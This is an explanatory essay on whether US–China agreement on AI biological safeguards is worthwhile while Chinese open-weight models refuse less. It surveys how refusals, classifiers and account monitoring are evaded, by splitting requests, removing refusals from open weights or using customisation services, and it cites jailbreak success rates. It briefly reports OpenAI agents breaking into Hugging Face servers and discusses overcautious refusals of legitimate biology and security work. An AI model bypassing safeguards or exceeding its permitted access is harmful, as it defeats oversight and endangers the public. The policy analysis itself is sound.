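# Is US–China coordination on AI biological safeguards pointless while open Chinese models refuse less?

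## Model safeguards, open weights and what could be coordinated

AI biological safeguards are measures that keep large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, from helping someone make a biological weapon. American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models. The best-known American firms usually run theirs as a service that they can monitor, block and update, while the best-known Chinese firms usually release theirs for anyone to download, after which the developer has very little control. Whether the two countries would gain anything by agreeing on common safeguards depends partly on how the safeguards work and which of them still work after a model is downloaded.

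A model-level safeguard is a measure in a model, or in the service running it, that stops it giving dangerous help. It is separate from controls on laboratories and materials, such as synthesis screening, in which DNA and RNA manufacturers check orders and customers. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads the research institute's work on AI and biotechnology, calls getting information out of a model "one small step" on a long pathway. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. Model-level safeguards act only on the informational part of that pathway.

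### A request to a closed model

People can use a closed model only through its developer's service or through hosts the developer has licensed. Suppose a user of one such model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, asks why an experiment with a respiratory virus keeps failing. The question is dual-use because it could come from a vaccine researcher or from someone planning harm. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, gives this kind of troubleshooting as an example of the help OpenAI restricts for ordinary users.

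The first safeguard is the model's own training. Developers collect example conversations in which an assistant declines to explain, say, how to acquire a dangerous pathogen, and train the model to imitate them. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a reward signal built from human preferences pushes it towards the better ones. The trained model refuses such requests, meaning it withholds the substance of what the user wanted, even if it stays polite and offers something general instead. OpenAI also trains Astra against jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a refusal) and has given it a stricter boundary that the company can switch on in high-risk situations.

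Refusal training changes a model's surface behaviour but leaves the underlying capability in place, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), an issue brief from an industry body for developers of the most advanced models. To stop a model from having that capability, a developer would have to keep the relevant knowledge out of the training text, a method called pretraining data filtering. In July 2025, only some of the Forum's members mentioned this method in their safety frameworks.

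If the model starts to answer anyway, filters can still block the response, which also counts as a refusal. As Astra writes, small classifiers monitor its internal activations, the numbers passing through the network, for patterns that suggest harmful content is coming. If they detect one, the service pauses the text before it reaches the user and runs a separate check, after which the answer either resumes or stops. A two-stage filter also scans every conversation. The fast first stage flags anything on a sensitive topic, and a slower reasoning model then classifies the response using a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if it is high-risk. These filters would probably block an answer to the question about the respiratory virus, since OpenAI uses them to withhold more dual-use help than the model's training alone does.

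Anthropic, the developer of Claude, built its filter differently. When a biology classifier fires in its Fable 5 model, Opus 5, a model with less biological ability, answers the request instead. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company accepted the annoyance this causes and launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked because its tests suggested that the model could give a malicious user significant uplift, an increase in the chance of success over what the person's other resources would allow. An update in August 2026 cut these hand-offs by about 85 per cent, largely by letting through questions about health and schoolwork. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, and Anthropic conceded that this left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research.

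A patient attacker, though, would split the work into harmless-looking requests and perhaps spread them over several accounts, which the Frontier Model Forum lists as a way past filters. So developers also watch accounts over time. At OpenAI, an account that crosses a risk threshold gets a deeper automated review and sometimes a human one. The company can then add monitoring, restrict what its user may ask, or ban the account. Anthropic has banned and reported accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

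OpenAI says it relies so heavily on this kind of persistence because it expects that an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps, and that each refusal, block or ban would add friction. It therefore worries less about a single answer slipping through. OpenAI presents this as a hypothesis, which outsiders can't easily check because the company shares the underlying threat scenarios only with selected third parties.

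The vaccine researcher blocked by the filter can apply for access under the terms in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. The applicant must belong to an organisation, prove their identity, and describe a research purpose that fits the organisation's mission. The organisation must name someone to oversee the access, report suspected misuse within 24 hours, and accept that OpenAI can suspend access at will. Approved users are still monitored and still cannot get the most dangerous kinds of help. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, the company also sponsors access to GPT-Rosalind, a separate model for the life sciences, for developers of defences against biological threats.

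Anthropic was already vetting some users by hand in 2025 and exempting them from its classifiers. It has since made the exemption a separate product. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model; the public gets Fable, with safeguards that block or limit it in risky areas, and vetted organisations get Mythos. The same weights can therefore be offered as two quite different products, depending on the service around them.

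### What the developer loses when it publishes the weights

Weights are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves. An open-weight model has weights that its developer has published, so anyone with the hardware can run and alter it. Many developers who publish weights keep their training data and code private, so an open-weight model is not necessarily "open source".

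If a user sends the question about the respiratory virus to an open-weight model running on their own machine, the developer does not see it. There is no log, no account to ban, and no filter on the output unless the user installs one. *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good*, an explainer for biosecurity policy readers, notes that a cloud company hosting an open model may still keep its own records, but users do not have to go through such a company.

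Refusal training is part of a model's weights, so people who download an open model get both the training and the ability to undo it. RAND found safeguard removal, which means altering a downloaded model so that it no longer refuses, "pretty trivial and low-cost" on the open models that Guerra's team tested. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an older case in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. Some methods might make safeguards last longer, and researchers are still working on them.

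The developer also can't recall open weights after releasing them. If OpenAI learns of a new jailbreak, it can retrain a classifier and apply it to every user. A developer of open weights can publish a better model, but the old copies keep working. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, that open weights have "no undo button". Licences don't restore the developer's control. Meta's terms forbade military use, but its models were allegedly used in Chinese military work.

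Closed models can be tampered with too, as RAND points out. Zhan and colleagues removed the protections from one using its developer's own customisation service. But the developer of a closed model still has a chance to notice tampering and respond.

Publishing weights also has benefits. Open models let researchers inspect a system, and let hospitals or companies run one without sending their data to a third party. They can also help defenders. CBS News reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the site where developers publish most open models, its staff used open-weight models to investigate because Claude's safeguards wrongly flagged their reverse engineering as an attack. It also reports that more than 70 companies signed a July 2026 letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights, while acknowledging that the risks are real.

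### Three possible objects of an agreement

Refusal coordination means that US and Chinese developers, or their governments, adopt a common minimum set of biological requests that models must refuse, and of safeguards to enforce those refusals. An agreement could cover which requests to refuse, which tests to use, or the conditions for releasing weights. These are easy to confuse, but they would require very different things of developers.

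**A common list** would draw the line between allowed and forbidden help. Each company now draws its own line, and Anthropic moved its line for Fable 5 a long way within weeks. A common list would therefore more plausibly be a minimum, covering requests that no developer should fulfil, with each company free to refuse more. A list precise enough to enforce might also be sensitive, since OpenAI keeps its own detailed scenarios private because they could help an attacker. The two sides might then have to share details that neither wants to publish.

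**Common tests** would measure whether a model's safeguards do what the developer claims. One example is BioTIER, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, which contains requests a model should refuse and harmless ones it should answer. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9 per cent of the former and allowed 95.3 per cent of the latter. The harmless requests are needed because a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. For an open-weight model, testers would also have to repeat the test after trying to remove the safeguards, because the intact model's score is a poor guide to how the version a determined user is running a week later will behave.

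Shared testing would be new for American firms as well. The Frontier Model Forum found refusal training and automated monitoring in every member's framework, but the frameworks did not specify which techniques suit biological risks. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique of how Anthropic judged that model's chemical and biological risk, says the company disclosed no independent assessment of that risk.

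**Common conditions for releasing weights** might require a developer to show, before publishing a model, that it lacks certain biological capabilities or that its safeguards withstand tampering. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of release along these lines. They found no commonly adopted standard in 2025, and observed that one company can freely publish a model that another would think too dangerous to release. The US government's 2024 report on open weights concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting them, but recommended building the capacity to monitor them and act. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern because the risks cross borders and nobody can reverse a release.

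Washington and Beijing could agree on a list of what models should refuse but leave every developer free to publish weights, in which case users could edit the promised refusals. They could also agree to withhold the weights of the most biologically capable models without settling on a common list. An argument that defeats one of these agreements may not apply to another.

### The developers

The American developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest models closed. The main Chinese developers of open-weight models are DeepSeek, whose R1 surprised the industry in January 2025; Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among the most downloaded in the world; Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi; and Z.ai, which makes GLM. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) describes DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot as cheaper competition for OpenAI and Anthropic, with models that customers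 can host and adapt themselves. Hall argues in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that the popularity of Chinese open models exposes the limits of safeguards that depend on the developer staying in control.

US models tend to be closed and Chinese models open, but there are exceptions in both countries. In 2025 OpenAI published the gpt-oss models, its first open weights since 2019, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions alongside releases from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Meta released Muse Glimmer with open weights in August 2026, and Google and Microsoft both signed the July letter. In China, Alibaba released the latest edition of its flagship Qwen series without its weights, Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. France's Mistral is also well known for its open-weight models,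 and an agreement between Washington and Beijing would not bind it.

Sceptics argue that agreeing with China on refusals would achieve nothing, because an attacker refused by one model can download another that refuses less. Supporters reply that coordination would still make attackers' work harder, influence what developers consider normal, and restrict access to capabilities that open models do not yet have.

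## The case that coordinating refusals is pointless

The sceptics' case rests on an idea from economics about how separate efforts combine. Protection from biological attack is a public good, meaning that it benefits everyone, including people who did nothing to provide it. In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that the amount of a public good sometimes depends only on the smallest contribution, which he called the weakest-link case, and sometimes only on the largest, which he called best shot. Economists had usually assumed that it was the sum of what each person contributes.

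Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, explains the three cases with a city under attack. If the city's safety depends on the overall strength of one wall, every builder's work adds to it. If the wall varies in height, only its lowest point matters. If there are several walls, only the highest one does. Writing X for the protection everyone gets, and x₁, x₂ and so on for what each party contributes, the three rules are:

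- Sum: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Weakest link: X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)
- Best shot: X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Some cases fall between an ordinary sum and a weakest link. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer 1985), a short correction to the original paper, ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and gives each a weight. The result is the ordinary sum if every weight is 1, and the weakest link if the smallest contribution has a weight of 1 and the rest have 0. With weights in between, the least careful party matters most, but the others still matter somewhat.

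In the pure weakest-link case, any effort above the weakest party's is wasted. Suppose two American developers block 95 of every 100 dangerous requests and a Chinese developer blocks 10. An attacker with access to all three will use the Chinese model and get 90 answers. Even if the Americans spent a year improving their filters to block 99, the attacker would still get 90. In Varian's model, each party matches the other's effort up to the level it would choose if the outcome depended on it alone. Neither goes above the other, because the extra effort costs money and doesn't reduce the chance of failure.

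But the algebra also gives a reason to coordinate. Parties who match each other can get stuck at any common level, from nothing up to the highest the less willing one would accept. Varian notes that a legal standard of care could steer them towards the best of these levels, and a common minimum for AI safeguards would be such a standard. Experiments also offer some support for optimism. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted that free riding, or leaving others to provide the good, would be lowest under the weakest-link rule, and their experiments strongly confirmed it.

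If safeguards are a weakest-link problem, that is a reason to help the weakest developer improve. To conclude that coordination is pointless, a sceptic must also explain why nobody can strengthen that developer's safeguards.

### The argument in full

The complete argument fills that gap with a claim about published weights:

1. An attacker will use whichever available model helps most.
2. Open Chinese models are nearly as capable as the best closed American ones.
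3. Open Chinese models refuse fewer dangerous requests.
4. Anyone who downloads an open model can remove its remaining refusals, and nobody can recall the copies.
5. A common refusal rule would therefore leave the attacker's best option unchanged.
6. The rule would still get in the way of legitimate biologists, so it would have a cost and no benefit.

The claim about capability became much more popular after 16 July 2026, when Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* put the remaining gap at "say 3-5 months"; people had previously argued over six to nine. The AI commentator Zvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed six months. For slightly older open models, Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, relayed an estimate of four to seven months from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. But the Institute's estimate is for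 cybersecurity, while the other two are for general ability. On biology, the newsletter ChinaTalk says that leading Chinese and Western models score similarly on tests of dual-use knowledge.

The claim that Chinese models refuse less is less disputed, although much of the commentary supports it with evidence from outside biology. Just Security calls Chinese safeguards "consistently weak" because, in a US government test, a DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams. In biology, SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found a gap of more than 90 percentage points between the most and least cautious of 52 models. Zvi passes on reports that Kimi K3 had no biology safeguards.

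A sceptic would say that even if Moonshot had made K3 refuse dangerous requests reliably, somebody would have removed those refusals within weeks of downloading the model. A promise from Beijing couldn't reverse that. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) observes that open releases risk spreading powerful capabilities beyond the control of the Chinese government and everyone else. An agreement signed today would therefore apply only to future models.

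Refusals do burden biologists, and Anthropic gives examples of legitimate work that can look dangerous. Researchers making a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood pressure drug captopril came from work on the toxic parts of snake venom.

Blocked researchers can switch models too, though, which is a problem for the sceptic. In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, Andrew Ng describes asking two American models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to look for security flaws in his team's own software. Both refused, so the team did the review with two Chinese open models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. This was cybersecurity, but a blocked biologist could do much the same. Refusals hinder honest users much only if switching is hard, and in that case they hinder attackers somewhat too. The sceptic can reply that universities and drug companies have rules about which models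 their staff may use, whereas attackers don't. That is plausible, but the argument then depends on how much harder switching is for biologists than for attackers, and none of the numbered premises covers that.

### Two conclusions that need different evidence

"American safeguards are pointless" and "coordinating with China on refusals is pointless" are different claims, though people often treat them as the same. Some notation helps explain why. Let C be the help an attacker would get from the best closed American model if it had no safeguards. Let L be the help that leaks through its actual safeguards. Let O be the help available from the best open model after somebody has removed its refusals.

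An attacker who can use both models gets the larger of L and O. If the American developer dropped its safeguards, the attacker would get the larger of C and O. American safeguards are therefore pointless only if O is at least as large as C, meaning the open model is already at least as useful to an attacker as the closed one would be without safeguards. With invented values of 10 for C, 3 for L and 6 for O, the safeguards hold the attacker to 6 instead of 10, which is a large benefit even though the open model never refuses.

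Now suppose the United States and China agree on a common refusal rule. Chinese models would refuse more when first downloaded, which might reduce L. But O would not change, because O is already the value after somebody has removed the refusals, so the attacker would still get 6. In this example, coordinating refusals achieves nothing, even though American safeguards are valuable.

If Chinese models caught up completely with American ones but their refusals were very hard to remove, American safeguards would be useless on their own, and an agreement that got Chinese developers to match them would be very valuable. Chinese progress therefore mainly affects whether American safeguards are worth having on their own, while the value of coordination depends much more on whether refusals can survive in published weights.

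On the first of those questions, Anthropic says that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities "they could not find anywhere else", which would put C above O. Anthropic made this claim in August 2026, after Kimi K3 came out, but it was assessing its own product and didn't publish a comparison with K3 alongside the claim.

The notation leaves out differences between attackers. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Zvi notes that it isn't easy to run locally. O isn't an option for someone who can't run or alter such a model, so the refusals in ordinary products still matter for that person. This is Hirshleifer's in-between case, where the stronger contributions keep some weight. The argument that coordination is completely pointless holds only if those weights are zero, which would mean that every attacker worth worrying about can get the best open model, remove its refusals and run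 it.

Nor does the argument cover agreements to withhold weights or filter training data, which could slow the growth of O itself.

### Who actually says this

It is hard to find anyone who asserts either conclusion outright under their own name. The closest example is second-hand. After Kimi K3's release, Zvi complained about people who wanted American companies to take down their classifiers because the "genie is out of the bottle", which is at least close to claiming that American safeguards are pointless. But Zvi names nobody and thinks these people are badly wrong, so his complaint is weak evidence of what they believe or how many of them there are. In his account, they also say nothing about negotiating with Beijing.

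David Sacks, an investor who advises the White House on technology, comes closest to dismissing cooperation. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), he responded to K3 by writing that "the rest of the world won't play by our rules" if America bogs itself down. Axios took him to be objecting to approval requirements that Beijing would never accept. He opposed federal pre-approval of new models and bans on data centres, but still favoured "addressing risks in a targeted way", which could include biological safeguards. He also doubts that China would follow American rules, whereas the numbered argument is meant to hold even if China signs up and keeps its word.

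Other writers accept that nobody can control open weights but draw quite different conclusions. Stout's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that export controls and bans on open models will fail because weights cost almost nothing to copy. He wants governments to concentrate on the companies that provide access to models, since they can see accounts, payments and patterns of use. This is in effect a case for safeguards on closed services. Semafor calls enforcing a ban on Chinese open models "futile" and recommends preparing for a world of powerful models without guardrails. It also judges that today's Chinese open models aren't capable enough to do much damage, which contradicts the premise that they have nearly caught up.

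The Counterfactual's *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* sets out most of the numbered premises. But its author, Sophie Kim, hopes researchers will make open-weight safeguards robust enough that the American restrictions she describes are never needed, so she evidently thinks the weakest safeguards could still be strengthened.

A 2025 post, *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, advises people whose main worry is losing control of AI not to campaign against the release of open models that could help amateurs make bioweapons. It estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that such models would cause around 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, mostly through a small added chance of a pandemic. But it argues that open models also help outside safety researchers and make the public more aware of what AI can do, and that these benefits probably outweigh the deaths.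 The post still calls for strong safeguards on closed models, and its estimate assumes that those safeguards work, because it compares open release with a world in which closed models are well protected.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Sceptics can also cite *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 article in AI as Normal Technology. In it, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that developers cannot make a model safe from misuse by working on the model alone. Their first example is phishing. A phishing email is just a persuasive email, and the malicious part is the attachment or linked web page, which the model has no access to. Developers could guarantee that a model never helps a phisher only by making it refuse to write emails.

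Narayanan and Kapoor also make this point about biology. They argue that the hard parts of an attack are practical, and that most questions a would-be bioterrorist might ask would concern synthetic biology in general, so a model could rule out helping only by refusing all bioengineering requests. Anthropic came close to doing this when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, so this trade-off has already arisen in practice.

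Their reasoning would apply equally if every developer in both countries had identical safeguards and nobody had published any weights, so it doesn't depend on attackers switching models. It does raise a problem for a shared list of forbidden requests, because a list limited to requests that could not be innocent would miss much of what an attacker needs, while a longer one would block ordinary research.

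Narayanan and Kapoor want the main defences to sit outside the model, but they say explicitly that aligning models isn't useless. They also see a possible advantage in the account monitoring that closed models allow, and suggest that fear of suspension or prosecution might deter some people. A short reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, is closer to their position than its title suggests. It argues that some measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful.

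One part of the 2024 essay is out of date. It plays down what models can tell a bioterrorist because information on creating pathogens was already on the internet. Anthropic now says that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and can give operational support on others, which is a different kind of help from looking something up.

### Spending the effort on synthesis screening instead

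If the best defences are outside the model, American and Chinese negotiators might do better to discuss those. ChinaTalk proposes adding synthesis screening to the agenda of official US–China talks on AI. Manufacturers that screen orders for genetic material compare each sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, check the customer, and then fill, delay or reject the order. An attacker who needs made-to-order genetic material has to get past this check whichever model gave the advice. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk*, a 2026 post, similarly argues that the effectiveness of physical chokepoints in general depends much less on whether models are open or closed.

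ChinaTalk reports that firms with roughly 80 per cent of the world's DNA synthesis capacity already screen orders voluntarily, and that China has about 34 per cent of the world's providers. The first figure measures capacity and the second counts companies, so we can't use them to work out how much of the unscreened 20 per cent is Chinese. At least two large China-linked firms, BGI Bio-Solutions and GenScript, belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members commit to screening orders and customers. But the consortium can't audit its members, punish evasion or compel outsiders to join.

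Neither country has a national law that requires screening. The Trump administration scrapped the previous American framework and promised a tougher one, but has not yet produced it. A Senate bill from Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, would make screening mandatory. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter calling for this requirement.

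ChinaTalk argues that screening is also easier to cooperate on. It distinguishes "contingent" cooperation, which works only if both sides keep their word, from "demonstrated" cooperation, in which each side does something it wants to do anyway and shows the other that it has. Arms control is contingent because a country that disarms while its rival cheats ends up weaker. Screening is demonstrated cooperation because neither government wants a pandemic to start within its borders, and each gains from checking its own suppliers whatever the other does.

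The two governments could first agree which sequences, order lengths and customer details to check. They could then exchange yearly figures on how many orders their suppliers screen and how many go to a human reviewer. ChinaTalk suggests leaving out details of suspicious customers at first, because neither government would want to disclose them.

Refusals fit this pattern less well. A developer that blocks biology questions may lose customers to one that answers them, as Anthropic and OpenAI lost Ng's team for a security review. Each side therefore has more reason to want the other to move first.

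Screening also has a weakest link, because a single badly regulated supplier could defeat the system for everyone, as ChinaTalk concedes. An attacker might also split an order between companies in different countries so that none of them sees all of it. To catch this, companies or governments would probably have to share information about particular orders, which is the sensitive kind of cooperation that ChinaTalk wants to put off. In Varian's analysis, a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as the number of parties grows, and DNA synthesis has many small suppliers.

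Even so, gaps in DNA synthesis screening are easier to close than gaps in model refusals. A supplier that starts screening stops shipping unchecked orders right away, but an AI developer that adopts a refusal rule leaves every existing copy of its earlier models unchanged. The exception is the benchtop synthesiser, a machine small enough for a laboratory bench that makes DNA on the spot. It is the nearest thing in DNA synthesis to open weights, since a manufacturer can't easily take back the machines it has sold. ChinaTalk describes these machines as "not yet magic pathogen printers". So if Washington and Beijing had time to settle only one of the two subjects, screening would be the better choice.

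The two governments probably don't have to choose between model safeguards and screening. ChinaTalk's proposal consists mostly of things each government would do at home, so it would take little negotiating time, and ChinaTalk also says that model safeguards help. The two measures act at different stages. If each would stop half of all attackers on its own, and they didn't tend to fail against the same people, only a quarter would get through both.

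That condition might not hold for long. Screening relies heavily on recognising known threats, and ChinaTalk raises the concern that AI will increasingly let people design new sequences. The 2025 post on open-weight releases predicts that much better screening and customer checks would remove most of the risk while models are only helping amateurs, but not once models can contribute substantially to advanced weapons research. Screening would then depend partly on models refusing to help design sequences that it can't recognise.

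## The case that coordination is still worth having

Supporters of coordination can accept the weakest-link picture and argue that Chinese models' lower refusal rate is, taken alone, a reason to talk to China. In the earlier example, if the Chinese developer started blocking 40 of every 100 dangerous requests instead of 10, the attacker would get 60 answers instead of 90. No improvement by the Americans could achieve that.

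The sceptic also assumes that nobody can strengthen the weakest safeguards. That might be true because Chinese developers are unwilling to do it, or because their models' refusals are too easy to remove. Diplomacy could make developers more willing, but only research could make the refusals harder to remove.

### Weakest-link games in the laboratory

Since the theory doesn't predict which common level of effort the parties will settle at, economists have tested it on people playing for money. The classic experiment comes from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Each player privately chooses an effort from 1 to 7, and then earns, in dollars:

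0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort)

Each player earns $1.30 if everyone chooses 7 and $0.70 if everyone chooses 1. A player who chooses 7 while another chooses 1 gets only 10 cents. In a group that is already at 7, dropping to 6 saves a player 10 cents of effort but loses 20 cents from the lower minimum, so the only reason to choose less than 7 is the fear that someone else will.

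In large groups that fear was enough. The players could not talk to each other, and in all seven groups of 14 to 16 people the lowest effort was 1 in every round after the third. But when the same two people played together throughout, 12 of 14 pairs reached 7. Weber, in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, combined these results with those of later experiments on similar games, taking the lowest effort in each group's fifth round:

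| People in the group | Number of groups | Lowest effort was 7 (best) | Lowest effort was 1 (worst) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Most of the loss in coordination comes from adding a third player to a pair, but pairs can fail too. Devetag and Ortmann (2006) note in *When and Why?*, a survey of these experiments, that the original pairs succeeded only if the experimenters kept the same partners together instead of reshuffling them.

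In their survey, Devetag and Ortmann nevertheless conclude that coordination failure is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it, because many ordinary things help: talking beforehand, seeing what others chose, playing for longer, and lowering the cost of effort. Talking seems to help more when it is binding. In *A Road to Efficiency through Communication and Commitment*, Avoyan and Ramos (2023) let players gradually commit to their stated intentions, and those players did better than players whose promises were not binding.

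AI safeguards depend a lot on how much developers lose by making more effort than their rivals. When van Huyck and colleagues removed the penalty for choosing more than the minimum effort, their large groups moved quickly to the highest effort, but effort collapsed again once the penalty returned. For an AI developer, the corresponding penalty is mostly losing honest biologists who get blocked and go elsewhere. A filter that blocked fewer honest users would reduce that penalty, so helping a rival build one might do more good than extracting a promise from that rival.

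The comparison with the laboratory has a serious weakness, though, because no player could profit from being the weakest link, whereas an AI company that refuses less may win customers. If that gain is large enough, the situation becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cutting its safeguards whatever the other does, and the success of the pairs is no longer much reason for optimism. The size of the gain depends on what the filters block. Hardly any paying customers want help with a biological weapon, so a company that adopts a narrow minimum should lose very little business. Blocking most of biology, as Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5, could lose a company much more.

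### Are the United States and China a pair?

It isn't obvious whether the players are the companies that train models or the governments that sign agreements. Counting companies is discouraging, because several in each country publish weights, and so do companies elsewhere, such as Mistral. According to The Wire China, 41 per cent of the models people download from Hugging Face come from Chinese companies, so most come from elsewhere.

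Most of those models don't matter here, however. A small model that answers every question about pathogens is not a weak link if its answers are no better than a textbook's. Only developers whose open models come close to the open frontier matter, and there are far fewer of them. If each government could also bind its own companies, only the governments would need to coordinate. As long as nearly all the strongest open models came from China and the United States, that would be roughly a two-player problem. A strong open model from a third country would change this, and the experiments suggest that one extra player can do a great deal of harm to coordination.

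Weber's own experiment tested a way round the problem by starting with two players and adding others, mostly one at a time, until there were twelve. In nine sessions the newcomers had seen every previous result. Three of those groups were still at 7 when they reached full size, three had fallen to 1, and three were in between. In three other sessions the newcomers didn't know the history, and all three groups ended at 1, as did all five groups that began with twelve people. So starting small sometimes works, if those who join later can see what the first two did.

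Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, recommends much the same order for diplomacy. Singer, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, accepts that the two countries can't make AI safe on their own, but thinks they have to "build the foundation for everyone else". Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing that takes part in unofficial talks with American experts, takes a similar view. Its *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* describes a growing recognition that some risks are too large for any country to handle alone.

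In the laboratory, letting players exclude each other works even better than growing a group slowly. Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2011), in *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games*, ran groups of 8 and of 24 in which two people interacted only if both wanted to. Players who worked hard excluded those who didn't, the excluded players raised their effort to get back in, and even the groups of 24 reached the maximum. But this worked because excluding a player also removed the harm from that player's low effort. A country that bans a poorly safeguarded model is still exposed to a pathogen that someone elsewhere makes with the model's help. Exclusion wouldn't protect that country, though it might work as a commercial punishment if hosting companies or large customers refused to host or use the model.

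### Raising the cost of an attack

The most direct argument for coordination is that better refusals make attackers' work harder even if they don't stop everyone. Someone who is refused has to rephrase the request, learn how to alter a model, pay for hardware, or trust someone else to do it. Some will give up, and others will make mistakes.

Knight and Singer (2026) and MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) both see the gap in refusals between Chinese and American models as a reason for the two countries to talk. In *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, published in Foreign Affairs, Knight and Singer cite US government research in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 accepted malicious instructions 12 times as often as leading American models. Standard jailbreaks got harmful responses from DeepSeek's model 94 per cent of the time, against 8 per cent for comparable American systems. These figures are for malicious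 use in general. For biology, MacCarthy and Schonander, in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, point to an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with bioweapons less reliably than American models did.

Knight and Singer mostly want the two countries to talk about testing. The countries would compare how they organise red teams, the groups that attack a model's safeguards to find weaknesses, without revealing the specific tricks that work. They would also discuss how to run what Knight and Singer call wet-lab proxy studies. In these, people with different levels of expertise work in a secure laboratory on harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, some with a model's help and some with only the published literature. Comparing the groups' results measures uplift directly and is more useful than a score on a written test.

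Knight and Singer suggest sharing methods for building content filters, usage restrictions and other controls that operate outside the model itself. They would rule out sharing anything that required access to a model's inner workings, since it could help a rival build better models. That is sensible for protecting trade secrets, but it limits the benefit for biological safety. The tools that are easiest to share would improve safeguards on DeepSeek's or Moonshot's own apps and hosted services, but not on copies that people run on their own machines.

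In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (Brookings Institution, 2026), MacCarthy and Schonander call the security of open models an unsolved technical problem that would benefit from collaboration. But safeguards that last in published weights have to come from how a developer trains the model, and discussing that in any detail would probably lead the two sides into subjects Knight and Singer want to avoid. Negotiators would have to decide whether a small loss of secrecy was worth it. Research on making refusals harder to remove seems a better candidate for collaboration than most, because it reveals relatively little about how to make a model more capable.

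The cost argument is therefore strongest for attackers who use Chinese models through an app or a website. It is weaker for those who download a model but don't know how to alter it, because they face only the refusals its developer trained into it. Unless the research succeeds, the argument does not apply to attackers who can remove those refusals.

### Shaping what developers regard as normal

A norm can influence future models, even though nobody can recall old weights. Knight and Singer cite gene editing as a precedent. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins to try to make them resistant to HIV. The Chinese government first hailed the work as a breakthrough, but punished him after scientists around the world condemned it. American senators proposed cooperation to prevent a race to the bottom. China later outlawed unauthorised editing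 of the human germline (the cells that pass genes on to children), required central government approval for research on editing human genes, and set up a national ethics committee.

Knight and Singer add that China's rules now match those of Europe and North America "at least on paper". The case also has other limits as a guide to AI. He Jiankui was one scientist whom the government could find and punish, and no large industry depended on letting others do the same. China also changed its rules after the children had been born, so if norms for AI safeguards took hold the same way, they would come after a disaster.

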